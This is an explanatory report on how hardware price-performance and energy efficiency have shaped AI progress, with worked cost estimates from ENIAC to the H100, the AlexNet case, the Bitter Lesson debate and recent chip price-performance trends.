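# Does AI progress depend on hardware efficiency? How the cost of computing shapes what AI can do and when it is used

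## What does it mean for AI progress to depend on hardware?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as chatbots, coding agents and image generators are computer programs, and the most capable ones need a great deal of computing. To make a model, developers set up a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a computer tunes these numbers against examples until the network predicts the examples well. Tuning the model and later using it both consist almost entirely of multiplications and additions. Compute is the amount of this arithmetic. Its usual unit is the FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A chip's speed is the number of these operations it does each second, written FLOP/s.

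The price of compute depends largely on hardware efficiency, because chips and electricity cost money. Hardware price-performance is the computation a dollar of hardware buys, adjusted for inflation, and energy efficiency is the computation a joule of electricity supports. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation from the research group Epoch AI, puts Nvidia's H100 chip at about $30,000 and 10^15 FLOP/s, or roughly 10^18 FLOP a year per dollar of purchase price. If AI progress depends on hardware efficiency, AI would be less capable or less widely used today had these two measures improved more slowly, but it is hard to say by how much.

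### Training and inference

Training is building a model from data, and inference is running the finished model. Language models read and write text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates that running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. Training takes about six, because the computer must also work backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations as running the model forwards.

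Training a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP. That would occupy a thousand H100s for about ten weeks at full rated speed, though real runs take longer because chips rarely reach it. A 1,000-token answer takes 2 × 10^14 FLOP, or a fifth of a second on one chip at full speed. Each answer uses little compute, but after 30 trillion tokens of use, inference has used as much as training did.

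In *GATE*, training is a fixed cost, and anyone who has the resulting model can copy it without limit, while inference is a cost that recurs with every use. Developers can also trade one for the other, for instance by having a smaller model produce many answers and keeping the best. *GATE* assumes that ten to a hundred times more inference compute can substitute for about ten times more training compute, but only within limits. Beyond those limits, running the model longer doesn't help it do a task that is too hard for it.

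### Why more training compute has tended to give better models

Researchers call the regularities behind large training runs scaling laws. Kaplan and colleagues trained language models of many sizes and measured their loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen. Loss fell smoothly as compute grew, in proportion to compute raised to the power of about −0.05. That exponent is small. Doubling compute lowers the loss by about 3%, a tenfold increase lowers it by about 11%, and halving it would take about a million times more compute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, writes the law with a floor:

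L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

Here C is compute, L is the loss, A and α are constants fitted to the data, and L∞ is a limit that the loss can't go below, however much compute is used. The law describes the range that researchers have measured and may not hold outside it.

Lower loss matters to users only if it makes a model more capable. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 experiments at Apple and found that accuracy on twelve common benchmarks also rises predictably with training compute. Curves fitted to smaller runs predicted the accuracy of runs up to 6.7 times larger to within about two percentage points on average. This is good evidence for models of one design, trained on one mix of data, but the link is looser across developers. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language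 Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that models trained with similar compute still differ widely in reasoning and in following instructions, so compute predicts average ability fairly well but the ability of any particular model poorly.

### Dollars, chips and algorithms

Some of that spread comes from differences in method. Hoffmann and colleagues, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), trained over 400 models and concluded that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Their own model, Chinchilla, used the same training compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but had a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. It beat Gopher across a wide range of tests and, by the two-operations rule, needed about a quarter of the compute per token to run. This improvement, which came without any change in chips, is a gain in algorithmic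 efficiency, meaning how little compute it takes to reach a fixed level of performance.

Money therefore turns into performance in two steps, as Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe it. Hardware price-performance converts dollars into operations, and algorithmic efficiency converts operations into performance. Hernandez and Brown had already combined the pieces into one quantity, effective compute, in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). Tom Davidson's report on the speed of AI development for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, states it as a product:

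effective compute = dollars spent × computation per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

The first two factors give physical compute, and the third is how much each operation achieves relative to a base year. If methods improve until one FLOP does what ten did in 2020, a run with the same physical compute has ten times the effective compute it would have had in 2020.

Because the factors multiply, their yearly growth factors multiply too. In a hypothetical year when spending grows fourfold and computation per dollar and algorithmic efficiency each double, effective compute grows 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 times. That is four doublings, two from spending, one from hardware and one from algorithms, so hardware accounts for a quarter of the growth when it is counted in doublings. Without the hardware improvement, effective compute would have grown eightfold. If computation per dollar doubled every year for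 ten years, that alone would multiply effective compute by 1,024.

This arithmetic is exact, but it does not show what would have happened if one factor had stayed constant, because the factors affect each other. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* discusses the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose V3 model matched or beat Llama 3 405B with about a tenth of the compute of comparable models. Epoch AI expects such savings to lead developers to spend more on compute, since each dollar now yields more. Cheaper chips could have the same effect, in which case some of the growth credited to "spending" would be due to hardware.

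Better algorithms can also take effect sooner than better hardware. *GATE* points out that a better algorithm improves every chip already installed, while a better chip helps only those who buy it. *GATE* also lists its use of a single number for algorithmic efficiency as a limitation, since an improvement may help more at one scale of compute than at another.

### When is an input the binding constraint?

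Every factor in the identity is necessary, since nothing gets built if any of them is zero, but knowing this does little to identify which one holds progress back. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) consider a similar problem, which is how a poor country should choose its first reforms. They assign each obstacle a multiplier, the gain in welfare from easing it slightly, and advise governments to start where the multiplier is largest. An obstacle with a multiplier of zero is not a binding constraint. For example, a country that taxes foreign borrowing heavily may gain almost nothing from abolishing the tax if nobody wants to invest there.

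In AI, the binding constraint is the input whose increase would raise output most, while more of the others would add little. Every model needs training data, for example, but data is not always the binding constraint. Kaplan and colleagues found that their power laws hold for each input only while the other inputs are plentiful. In their experiments, a model eight times larger needed about five times more data to avoid a performance penalty. A developer with a huge stock of text and few chips would therefore gain little from more text. With enough chips, the same stock of text would run short, and data would become the binding constraint.

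Bottlenecks also shift within the hardware industry. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), chip production grows only as fast as the slowest part of its supply chain, which in late 2025 was perhaps high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packed beside the processor. With more memory, manufacturers could ship more chips until another component or electricity ran short.

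The effective-compute identity is a product, so doubling any one factor doubles the result, and the formula alone doesn't show which factor is the binding constraint. That depends on how far anyone could have moved each factor at the time. Suppose a project falls short of its target by a factor of 1,000. If its backers could raise at most ten times more money, and known tricks would save a factor of five, only better hardware can supply the remaining factor of 20, so hardware is the binding constraint. Twenty years later, better chips may have cut the shortfall from 1,000 to 10. The same backers could then close it with money alone, so the constraint becomes their willingness to pay.

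Zach Brown and Alex Fogelson tell the history of AI in roughly this way in *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?*, an essay from MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They call hardware efficiency "the binding constraint on model capabilities over the last 70 years" and argue that hardware only recently became efficient enough for a burst of investment to bring AI within reach.

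### Possible, affordable, cheaper than a person

"Too expensive" can mean several things, and people arguing about AI and cost often switch between these meanings. A system is possible at any price once people know a method that would work and have the data for it. It is affordable once at least one large project, at a government or a very rich company, could pay to build it. It is cheaper than a human worker once its cost ratio, the cost of having the system do a task divided by the cost of having a person do it, falls below one.

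A hypothetical example shows how far apart these can be. Suppose researchers learn how to build a system that reviews commercial contracts as well as a lawyer who charges $200 per contract. Suppose also that the costs of training and running it both halve every year, and that no one will spend more than $1 billion on a single project.

| Year | Cost to train | Cost to review one contract | Cost ratio | What has changed |
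|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $16 billion | $51,200 | 256 | Possible, but nobody will pay to build it |
| 4 | $1 billion | $3,200 | 16 | One large project can afford to build it |
| 8 | $62.5 million | $200 | 1 | It matches the lawyer's fee |

The system exists only on paper for the first four years, and for the next four it is a working demonstration that no law firm has reason to use. Firms have a reason to use it from year 8, even though nobody makes a discovery that year. The developer must also recover the cost of training. If training costs $1 billion, it adds $100 to the cost of each contract when spread over ten million contracts, but only $10 when spread over a hundred million. A system with many users therefore becomes competitive sooner than the same system built for one firm.

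Brown and Fogelson estimate that the compute to train a model like Anthropic's Claude Opus costs about $105 million on 2026 hardware and would have cost $12 billion on 2012 hardware, if the methods and data had existed then. A state or one of the largest companies could have afforded that, but not a university laboratory. As the cost of a capability falls, smaller buyers can afford it too, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

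An AI system can be capable of a task but too expensive to be competitive. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's o3 model, which could solve visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI set but in its high-compute setting cost about $3,000 per task, more than any employer would pay for such work.

Under Davidson's definitions, AI can "readily" perform a task only if organisations would find it profitable to make the necessary changes and could make them within a year. Automating the task across the economy also requires enough chips to run a copy of the AI in place of every person who does the task. Even if the cost ratio is below one for a single contract, there may not be enough chips to review every contract.

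### The claim to test, and its rivals

This report examines the claim that cost, more than knowledge, often decides when AI is used. Brown and Fogelson argue that this was true historically, since many of the basic ideas existed decades before anyone could afford to carry them out. For the present, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, studied 420 visual work tasks that computer vision might take over. They estimate that individual firms would find it worthwhile to automate tasks that account for only about 11% of the pay for this work, though the share rises sharply if one system serves the whole economy. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* draws on related work to describe a similar pattern, with a first wave of automation where AI is already worth its cost and a slower second wave that depends on new business models or large falls in cost.

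One rival view is that AI progress is limited by ideas. On this view, a vast computer in 1960 would have been little use because there were no good AI methods to run on it, and today's methods may also lack an idea that more spending can't supply. Brown and Fogelson concede part of this, since backpropagation, the procedure for working out how to adjust each parameter, did not enter general use in AI until the mid-1980s. Davidson's framework assumes the view is wrong about the future, and that some amount of compute, perhaps an enormous one, would have been enough to train human-level AI with the ideas of 2020 and a few years of experiments. If human-level AI requires an idea that is still missing, the effective-compute identity does not measure progress towards human-level AI.

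The other rival view is that ability is the limit, because a lower price doesn't help if a system cannot do the job. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee, and a lower price per token would not have changed that result.

Cost and ability are hard to separate. Li and colleagues write that for modern AI "the binding constraint is accuracy", but in their model a firm can buy more accuracy through more data, a larger AI model or longer training, at a price that rises steeply near perfection. A firm that rejects a system as not good enough may therefore be declining to pay for a better one. One way to tell which is the limit is to see how use changes when prices fall and abilities stay the same. Use should spread to tasks that AI could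 already do if cost is the limit, whereas cheaper models will mostly do more of the same work if ability is. To test whether ideas are the limit, researchers can give old methods far more compute than their inventors had and see whether they come close to what newer ones achieve.

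## Did hardware hold AI back before 2012?

Neural networks and next-word prediction, the two central ideas behind today's language models, both predate the first integrated circuit. In an essay for MIT FutureTech that grew out of a talk by Neil Thompson, Brown and Fogelson cite such early ideas as part of their evidence that hardware was the main obstacle. They also argue that cheaper computing would have brought the missing algorithms and data sooner. Their case rests on some history and one large calculation. The calculation contains an error that invalidates one of its conclusions but not the main one.

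### Early ideas, small machines

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed in a 1948 paper that statistics can predict the next piece of an English text from the pieces before it. The paper also introduced entropy as a way to score such predictions, and the loss that developers now measure is based on it. In 1957 Frank Rosenblatt invented the perceptron, which multiplies each input by an adjustable weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. By 1962 he was discussing "deep" networks, with several layers of these units. Other researchers discovered early versions of backpropagation several times before it came into general use.

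Putting these ideas into practice took decades. IBM's Candide, a translation system from 1988, learned from the Canadian parliament's records, which exist in both English and French. According to Brown and Fogelson, the records contained just enough text to train an n-gram model, which predicts each word from the few before it by counting how often word sequences occur. In 1990 Jeffrey Elman proposed predicting the next word with a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from each word to the next.

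Some researchers blamed hardware at the time. In a 1990 review of thirty years of neural networks, Bernard Widrow and Michael Lehr noted that most researchers simulated their networks on ordinary serial computers, and that "speed limitations" kept the networks "relatively small". This is better evidence than hindsight, because they wrote it before larger networks had succeeded. But it doesn't show that larger networks would have worked with the training methods of 1990.

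Brown and Fogelson answer that more computing would have improved the methods too. Impressive results would have shown which research was promising and attracted people and money to it. Data also depended on hardware, since the text that language models learn from exists largely because hundreds of millions of people could afford computers to write on. Even digitising printed books takes good character recognition, which is itself an AI technology.

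The blog Bayesian Investor made a related case in 2017, drawing on the economist Robin Hanson. In several fields algorithms have improved about as fast as hardware, and Hanson argues that this is because hardware progress causes algorithmic progress. The blogger adds that faster machines let people test more algorithms, but suspects that selection partly explains the pattern, because people rarely study algorithms in fields where they have stopped improving.

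### What today's training run would have cost

Brown and Fogelson ask whether early researchers could have just bought more hardware. To find out, they estimate the cost of a training run of 10^26 FLOP, their figure for a model like Claude Opus, on machines from three periods. For each of the two older machines, they add the purchase price to the lifetime electricity cost, divide by the number of operations the machine could do in its lifetime, and multiply by 10^26.

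ENIAC, the US Army's general-purpose electronic computer of 1946, cost $487,000 to build and drew 150 kilowatts. Nine years of electricity at two cents per kilowatt-hour adds about $237,000, for a total of $724,000, or about $12 million in 2026 dollars. Running nonstop at 500 operations a second, ENIAC could have done 1.4 × 10^11 operations in those nine years, so 10,000 operations cost about 86 cents in 2026 dollars. The full run would have needed 700 trillion ENIACs and cost about $9 × 10^21, about 70 million times the world economy's current annual output.

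TITAN was the world's largest supercomputer in 2012. It cost $97 million, including an upgrade, and seven years of electricity adds about $30 million. Its peak speed was 2.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Brown and Fogelson assume that a training run would have used a quarter of that, based on output from Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 that described the figure as historically reasonable. At that rate, one TITAN would do 1.5 × 10^24 operations in seven years, so the run would need 67 of them. Including electricity, they would have cost $8.5 billion at the prices of the time, or about $12 billion in 2026 dollars.

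The estimate of today's cost uses a rental price. An H100 GPU running at 40% of its peak of 990 trillion FLOP/s needs about 70 million hours to do 10^26 operations. At $1.50 an hour, that costs $105 million.

By late 2026, $1.50 an hour was too low a price for an H100. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the H100's implied rental price at $2.95 an hour on 28 November, which raises the cost of the run to $207 million. The price also depends on how it is measured. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. At those rates, the run would cost $192 million or $248 million.

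| Machine | Useful speed (FLOP/s) | Needed for 10^26 FLOP | Cost in 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENIAC, 1946 | 500 | 700 trillion machines for nine years | $9 × 10^21 |
| TITAN, 2012 | 6.8 × 10^15 | 67 machines for seven years | $12 billion |
| H100 at $1.50 an hour | 4 × 10^14 | 70 million chip-hours | $105 million |
| H100 at $2.95 an hour | 4 × 10^14 | 70 million chip-hours | $207 million |

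The three machines do different kinds of arithmetic. ENIAC worked with ten-digit decimal numbers. TITAN's rating is for 64-bit numbers, which carry about 16 digits, while the H100's is for 16-bit numbers, which carry about three. Nvidia rates the H100 at only 67 trillion FLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic. At that speed and $1.50 an hour, the run would cost about $1.6 billion, and the cost would have fallen about eightfold since TITAN instead of 114-fold.

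Neural networks tolerate low-precision numbers, so the saving from lower precision is real for AI, though some of the credit belongs to the researchers who worked out how to train networks that way. A team in 2012 would probably have used 32-bit numbers, which TITAN's graphics chips processed about three times faster than 64-bit ones, and could have done the run for roughly $4 billion.

Even if the 1946 estimate were a million times too high, the run would still have cost more than the world produces in a year. The estimate is more likely too low, because ENIAC's working memory held only twenty numbers. If costs fell at a steady rate between ENIAC and TITAN, the run would still have cost about $1.7 trillion in 2000. No government or company would have paid that, so hardware alone ruled out a model of today's size until at least some time in the 2000s.

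### Checking the ratios

Brown and Fogelson report that cost fell 719 trillion-fold from ENIAC to TITAN. Their own inputs give 719 billion-fold (7.2 × 10^11), so the published figure is a thousand times too large. The same error affects two other figures. They report that the improvement before 2012 was more than 6 trillion times the improvement since, but the correct figure is about 6 billion. They also report that hardware efficiency grew almost 2,000 times more than investment between 1946 and 2012. The corrected figure is 1.7 times, a very small difference over 66 years.

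A more serious problem with the second comparison is that it counts hardware efficiency on both sides. For investment, it uses growth of 1.5 times a year until 2012 and 4.3 times a year since, across notable machine-learning models. Compounded over 66 years, 1.5 times a year gives growth by a factor of 4.2 × 10^11. If this were growth in dollars, a project that cost as much as ENIAC in 1946 would have had a successor in 2012 costing more than 20,000 times today's world output. The rates make sense only as growth in training compute, which is spending multiplied by computation per dollar, so they already include hardware efficiency.

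The figures are more useful as measures of compute, because we can then work out how much of the growth in training compute came from better hardware. Dividing the growth in compute by the gain from better hardware gives the growth in spending.

| Period | Gain in computation per dollar | Growth in training compute | Implied growth in spending | Hardware's share of the doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
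| 1946–2012 | 7.2 × 10^11 (39 doublings) | 4.2 × 10^11 (39 doublings) | About 0.6 times | About 100% |
| 2012–2026 | 114 (7 doublings) | 7.4 × 10^8 (29 doublings) | About 6.5 million times | 23% |

On this reading, better hardware accounts for essentially all of the growth in compute before 2012, and spending per model hardly changed. The early growth rate is an extrapolation, since nobody trained machine-learning models in 1946, but the result doesn't depend much on its exact value. If compute had grown by a factor of 1.6 a year instead of 1.5, hardware would still account for 88% of the growth.

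Hardware's later share is less certain. It falls to 20% at the November 2026 rental price, and to about 10% if one compares TITAN and the H100 in 64-bit arithmetic. *On AI and Compute* summarises an earlier analysis by Ryan Carey that would put the share in a similar range, between a twelfth and a quarter. OpenAI had found that compute in the largest projects doubled every 3.5 months from 2012, and Carey pointed out that computation per dollar was growing 4 to 12 times more slowly.

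So Brown and Fogelson's main historical claim still holds after the corrections, although the gap they describe between hardware and investment before 2012 needs restating. Hardware accounted for about two-thirds of the doublings over the whole 80 years. Brown and Fogelson then outline three scenarios for what happens if the recent spending boom has to slow.

### AlexNet

The best test of whether hardware held back older ideas is the image classifier now called AlexNet, which started the current period of AI. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton described it in 2012 in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. It had 60 million parameters and was trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. In that year's ImageNet contest, a variant of it failed to include the right label among its five best guesses for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the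 runner-up.

AlexNet was a convolutional network, a design researchers had used to read handwritten digits since the late 1980s. Such a network slides the same small filters across the whole image, so it can recognize a pattern anywhere after learning it in one place. But Krizhevsky and his co-authors wrote that these networks had been "prohibitively expensive to apply in large scale to high-resolution images". Graphics processing units (GPUs), chips made for video games that do many simple calculations at once, made this practical. Training AlexNet on two gaming cards took five to six days.

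Hardware limited the network's size. Each card had three gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole network, so the team split the network across two cards that communicated only at certain layers. The two-card version's five-guess error rate was 1.2 percentage points lower than that of a one-card version with half as many filters in each convolutional layer. The team expected their results to improve if they just waited for faster GPUs and bigger datasets.

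AlexNet also differed from older networks in its design and training. Krizhevsky and colleagues replaced the usual response function of each artificial neuron, a smooth curve that flattens out at both ends, with the rectified linear unit (ReLU), or max(0, x). In a smaller test network, ReLUs brought the training error down to 25% six times faster than the traditional function did. The team wrote that they could not have experimented with networks this large using the traditional functions. They also used dropout, a recent technique that switches off half the neurons at random in each training step so that they rely less on one another. Without it the network overfitted badly, meaning that it learned the peculiarities of its training images and did worse on new ones. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps, so it was practical only because computing had become cheap.

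The data was new as well. ImageNet had over 15 million labelled images, while most earlier sets had tens of thousands. Its makers collected the images from the web and paid people to label them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

A rough calculation suggests that these other ingredients mattered as much as the chips. At their rated speed of about 1.6 trillion FLOP/s each, the two cards did at most 1.6 × 10^18 operations in total. On TITAN's figures, that much computing cost about $200 in 2012. If costs had fallen at the same steady rate as before, it would have cost under $30,000 in 2000. Costs did not fall steadily, and the 2000 figure could be far too low, but a large company could have paid for AlexNet a decade early even at a hundred times that price. No company did, and in 2000 there was no ImageNet to train it on and little reason to expect success.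 Cheap GPUs let two graduate students and their supervisor run the experiment without persuading anyone to spend millions on it.

AlexNet also provides a check on the growth rates above. If its two gaming cards ran at a third of their rated speed, the training run used about 5 × 10^17 FLOP. Growth of 4.3 times a year for 14 years would raise that to 4 × 10^26, fairly close to the 10^26 that Brown and Fogelson assume for Claude Opus. If spending had grown at the same rate from the price of the two cards, about $500 each, it would have reached $740 billion.

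### The ideas that came late

Bayesian Investor reproduces a list by Geoffrey Hinton, one of AlexNet's creators, of four things that kept neural networks from working well. Labelled datasets were thousands of times too small, computers were millions of times too slow, and researchers set the networks' starting weights badly and used the wrong response function. Faster computers alone wouldn't have corrected the last two problems.

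These mistakes were serious because backpropagation passes a correction backwards through the network, multiplying it at each layer by the slope of the response function. One common choice, the logistic curve 1/(1 + e^(−x)), never has a slope above 1/4. After five such layers the correction has shrunk at least a thousandfold, unless large weights make up for it, and the early layers barely learn. A ReLU has a slope of 1 whenever its input is positive, so multiplying by the slope does not shrink the correction. Starting weights that are too small or too large cause a similar problem, making the signal fade or grow out of control as it passes from layer to layer.

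The blog's author sees the ReLU, max(0, x), as weak evidence for the hardware view. Its adoption was delayed because theorists believed that the response function had to be differentiable everywhere, and the ReLU is not. People found out that it worked by trying it, and cheap computing makes trying things easier. Better starting weights are mild evidence against the hardware view, because they came from thinking about the problem. This reading seems fair, though it's hard to say how long trial and error would have taken in either case.

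The transformer, the 2017 network design behind nearly all current language models, is harder to explain by hardware alone. In a transformer, each token can draw directly on every earlier one. Elman's recurrent networks had to read a text one token after another, whereas a transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at once, which suits GPUs very well. The design arrived about five years after researchers started training large networks on GPUs, which fits the claim that hardware steers algorithms. But someone still had to invent it, and nobody had done so in the preceding decades.

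A researcher given a modern computing cluster in 1960 could not have built a model like Claude Opus right away. Shannon's prediction task and Rosenblatt's units already existed, but there was no dependable way to train many layers of those units, no transformer and almost no digital text. Because experiments would have cost almost nothing, the researcher might have found backpropagation and the ReLU within years instead of decades, but this is a guess.

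Getting the text would have been the bigger problem, because a single machine would not have created the internet. Brown and Fogelson's argument about data depends on computing having been cheap for everyone, early enough for millions of people to write on the web. They acknowledge that their calculation leaves out the cost of that wider computing.

### The Bitter Lesson

*The Bitter Lesson*, a well-known essay by Richard Sutton (2019), argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation have proved "ultimately the most effective, and by a large margin". Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), attributes this ultimately to the falling cost of computation. Researchers plan as if their computing power were fixed, in which case building in human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve results. But over a period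 slightly longer than a typical project, far more computing power becomes available, and simpler methods that can use it overtake those built on human knowledge.

Sutton's examples come from four fields. In chess, the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract in a 1970s competition, and deep learning later relied even less on such knowledge. In vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites Hans Moravec, known for forecasting human-level AI from hardware prices, who had already observed in 1998 that AI performance tended to improve as fast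 as researchers got faster machines.

Sutton's examples support a somewhat weaker claim than his essay's most quoted lines. He writes that only the use of computation matters in the long run, but also that speech recognition improved when computation became plentiful and someone found a way to use it. Go programs needed search, but they also had to learn, by playing against themselves, to judge which side was winning. Search and learning are ideas too, and Sutton's point is that ideas of this kind keep improving results as computing gets cheaper, while human expertise encoded in programs eventually stops helping.

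The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week, in *A Better Lesson*, that human ingenuity had only moved to other parts of the work. People design convolutional networks to recognize an object wherever it appears in a picture, and a network that had to learn this from scratch would need many orders of magnitude more computation to train. People also choose the architecture and assemble and label the training data. Brooks concluded that the total cost of a solution should include all this work. The AlexNet paper supports at least part of his argument. It explains that the network is convolutional because such networks make "strong and mostly correct assumptions about the nature of images" and have far fewer connections to train.

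Other critics doubted that the pattern would continue. *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) objected that Sutton's examples of success came from closed-ended domains such as games and object classification, whereas common sense is open-ended. Much of this objection no longer holds, because language models can hold open-ended conversations although nobody wrote common sense into them. *Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (2022) summarises a reply by Csaba Szepesvári, who thought the history of AI was too short to show that more data and less structure always wins. He drew a different bitter lesson, that nobody can predict what will work.

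Leslie Kaelbling's reply in the same survey best reconciles the two sides. She argues that when data and computation are not free, fairly general built-in assumptions help a system learn from fewer examples. The value of such an assumption therefore depends on the price of computing. Convolution was worth building in when researchers had two gaming graphics cards to train on. Transformers, which build in fewer assumptions than convolutional networks, have become more widely used as computation has grown.

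## How fast is computing getting cheaper?

Computation per dollar doubled about every 1.7 years between ENIAC in 1946 and TITAN in 2012, according to Brown and Fogelson's figures. The most detailed estimate for recent years, which Epoch AI made in 2026, gives the same rate. It found that the performance buyers got per dollar spent on AI chips rose about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025. The match is partly luck, because the rate depends heavily on which chips, which kind of arithmetic and which prices one counts. However, the cost of renting a chip rose in 2026.

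### What a dollar bought from 2023 to 2025

The 2026 estimate covers 24 kinds of AI chip. For each quarter, Epoch AI divides the total performance of the chips sold by the total amount buyers paid for them:

performance per dollar = Σ (performance of each chip × units sold) ÷ Σ (price of each chip × units sold)

The result is an average weighted by spending, so a chip that takes half the quarter's money gets half the weight. Performance here means a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits (binary digits) in each number it works on. Without that multiplication, a chip would look twice as good merely for working on numbers half as long. Prices are in constant dollars of late 2025, and these are the figures for the last quarter of that year:

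| Chip | Performance per dollar (H100 = 1) | Spending in the quarter | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB300 | 2.33 | $32.0 billion | 53% |
| Nvidia GB200 | 1.76 | $15.5 billion | 26% |
| Google TPU v6e | 5.88 | $1.6 billion | 3% |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.38 | $1.3 billion | 2% |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 1.00 | $0.6 billion | 1% |
| All others | 2.42 | $9.0 billion | 15% |

The weighted average is 2.3, up from 0.9 in the first quarter of 2023. Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, while most of the money went to the H100. It then roughly doubled within a year as buyers moved to the GB200 and GB300 from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. By the end of 2025 these two chips accounted for four-fifths of spending, and the average rose only about 2% from the third quarter to the fourth.

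The trend estimate is imprecise because the data cover only twelve quarters and one change of hardware generation. The 90% interval for annual growth in performance per dollar is 36% to 66%. Over a decade, those rates would multiply performance per dollar by about 22 and 160, respectively. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives growth of 40% a year.

Some changes in performance per dollar have little to do with engineering. The H100's performance per dollar rose 25% between early 2023 and late 2025 because its price fell from $30,000 to $26,000 while prices in general rose. In the third quarter of 2024, buyers spent $3.4 billion on the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia made for China to comply with US export rules. It gave about a third of the H100's performance per dollar, and without it the average for that quarter would have been 8% higher.

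The estimate has other limits. It uses peak speeds from specification sheets and counts only the price of the chip, not the server, network or building. It also uses a single price for most chips over the whole period, so it misses later discounts. Its adjustment for number length can overstate the gains for developers who need longer numbers. On these figures, a GB300 costs about 1.6 times as much as an H100 and is about 3.8 times as fast, but in 8-bit arithmetic it is only 2.5 times as fast. The rest of the gain comes from its circuits for 4-bit numbers, which Nvidia made three times as fast as the 8-bit ones, although halving the length would normally only double the speed. A developer who needs 8-bit numbers therefore gets only about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar from a GB300 as from an H100.

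### Google's TPUs and Nvidia's margin

Google's TPU v6e, the best value in the table, gives 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as the GB300, but only the GB300's price includes the chip designer's profit. Google designed the TPU v6e mainly for its own data centres, so Epoch AI uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners, including their margin. The GB300's price is what Nvidia's customers pay. The comparison is therefore not a fair test of the two companies' engineering.

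The gap would disappear if about 60% of the GB300's price were Nvidia's margin. Nvidia reported company-wide gross margins above 70% for its fiscal years 2024 and 2025, so a GB300 may well cost no more to manufacture than a TPU for the same performance. Outside customers can't get the TPU at Google's cost either, because those who rent one through Google's cloud also pay Google's margin. Google and its partner Broadcom have begun to sell TPUs directly to other companies, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database behind these estimates, will use those prices in later figures.

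Sellers' margins can change the price of computing even when the technology stays the same. If a chip costs $12,000 to make and sells for $40,000, the seller's margin is 70%. If competition pushes the margin down to 40%, the price falls to $20,000 and computation per dollar doubles.

### Why earlier estimates were slower

For several years, the usual figure was a doubling of computation per dollar every 2.5 years. It comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* (2022), which covered 470 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021 and found a doubling time of 2.46 years, or about 33% growth a year. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) still quoted it. Over ten years, computation per dollar grows 17-fold at 33% a year and 54-fold at 49%.

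The estimates differ partly because of which chips they count. The 2022 study counted every chip model once, including gaming cards, regardless of sales. Among the 26 chips that researchers had used for well-known machine-learning models, the doubling time was 2.07 years, with an interval from 1.54 to 3.13 that includes the newer estimate. Epoch AI suspected that this faster rate partly reflected researchers switching to better cards over time, so it preferred 2.5 years. The 2026 measure includes such switching by design because it tracks spending.

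The number format probably matters more. The 2022 study measured ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, but by then AI developers had largely moved to shorter numbers and to tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) estimated from limited data that 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores runs about ten times faster than ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Halving the length of the numbers accounts for a factor of two. The 2022 study left out the remaining factor of five, or 2.3 doublings. Its trend amounts to 6.1 doublings in 15 years, and adding the missing 2.3 gives 8.4, or one every 1.8 years. This rough calculation suggests that the format accounts for most of the gap.

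Older estimates show the same trend. Bergal (2019), reviewed in the 2022 study, found that performance per dollar doubled every 4.4 years for 32-bit arithmetic and every 1.8 years for the fastest 16-bit arithmetic. The 1.8-year figure may be based on too few chips, because Bergal tracked only the best value available at each date, which left about nine data points.

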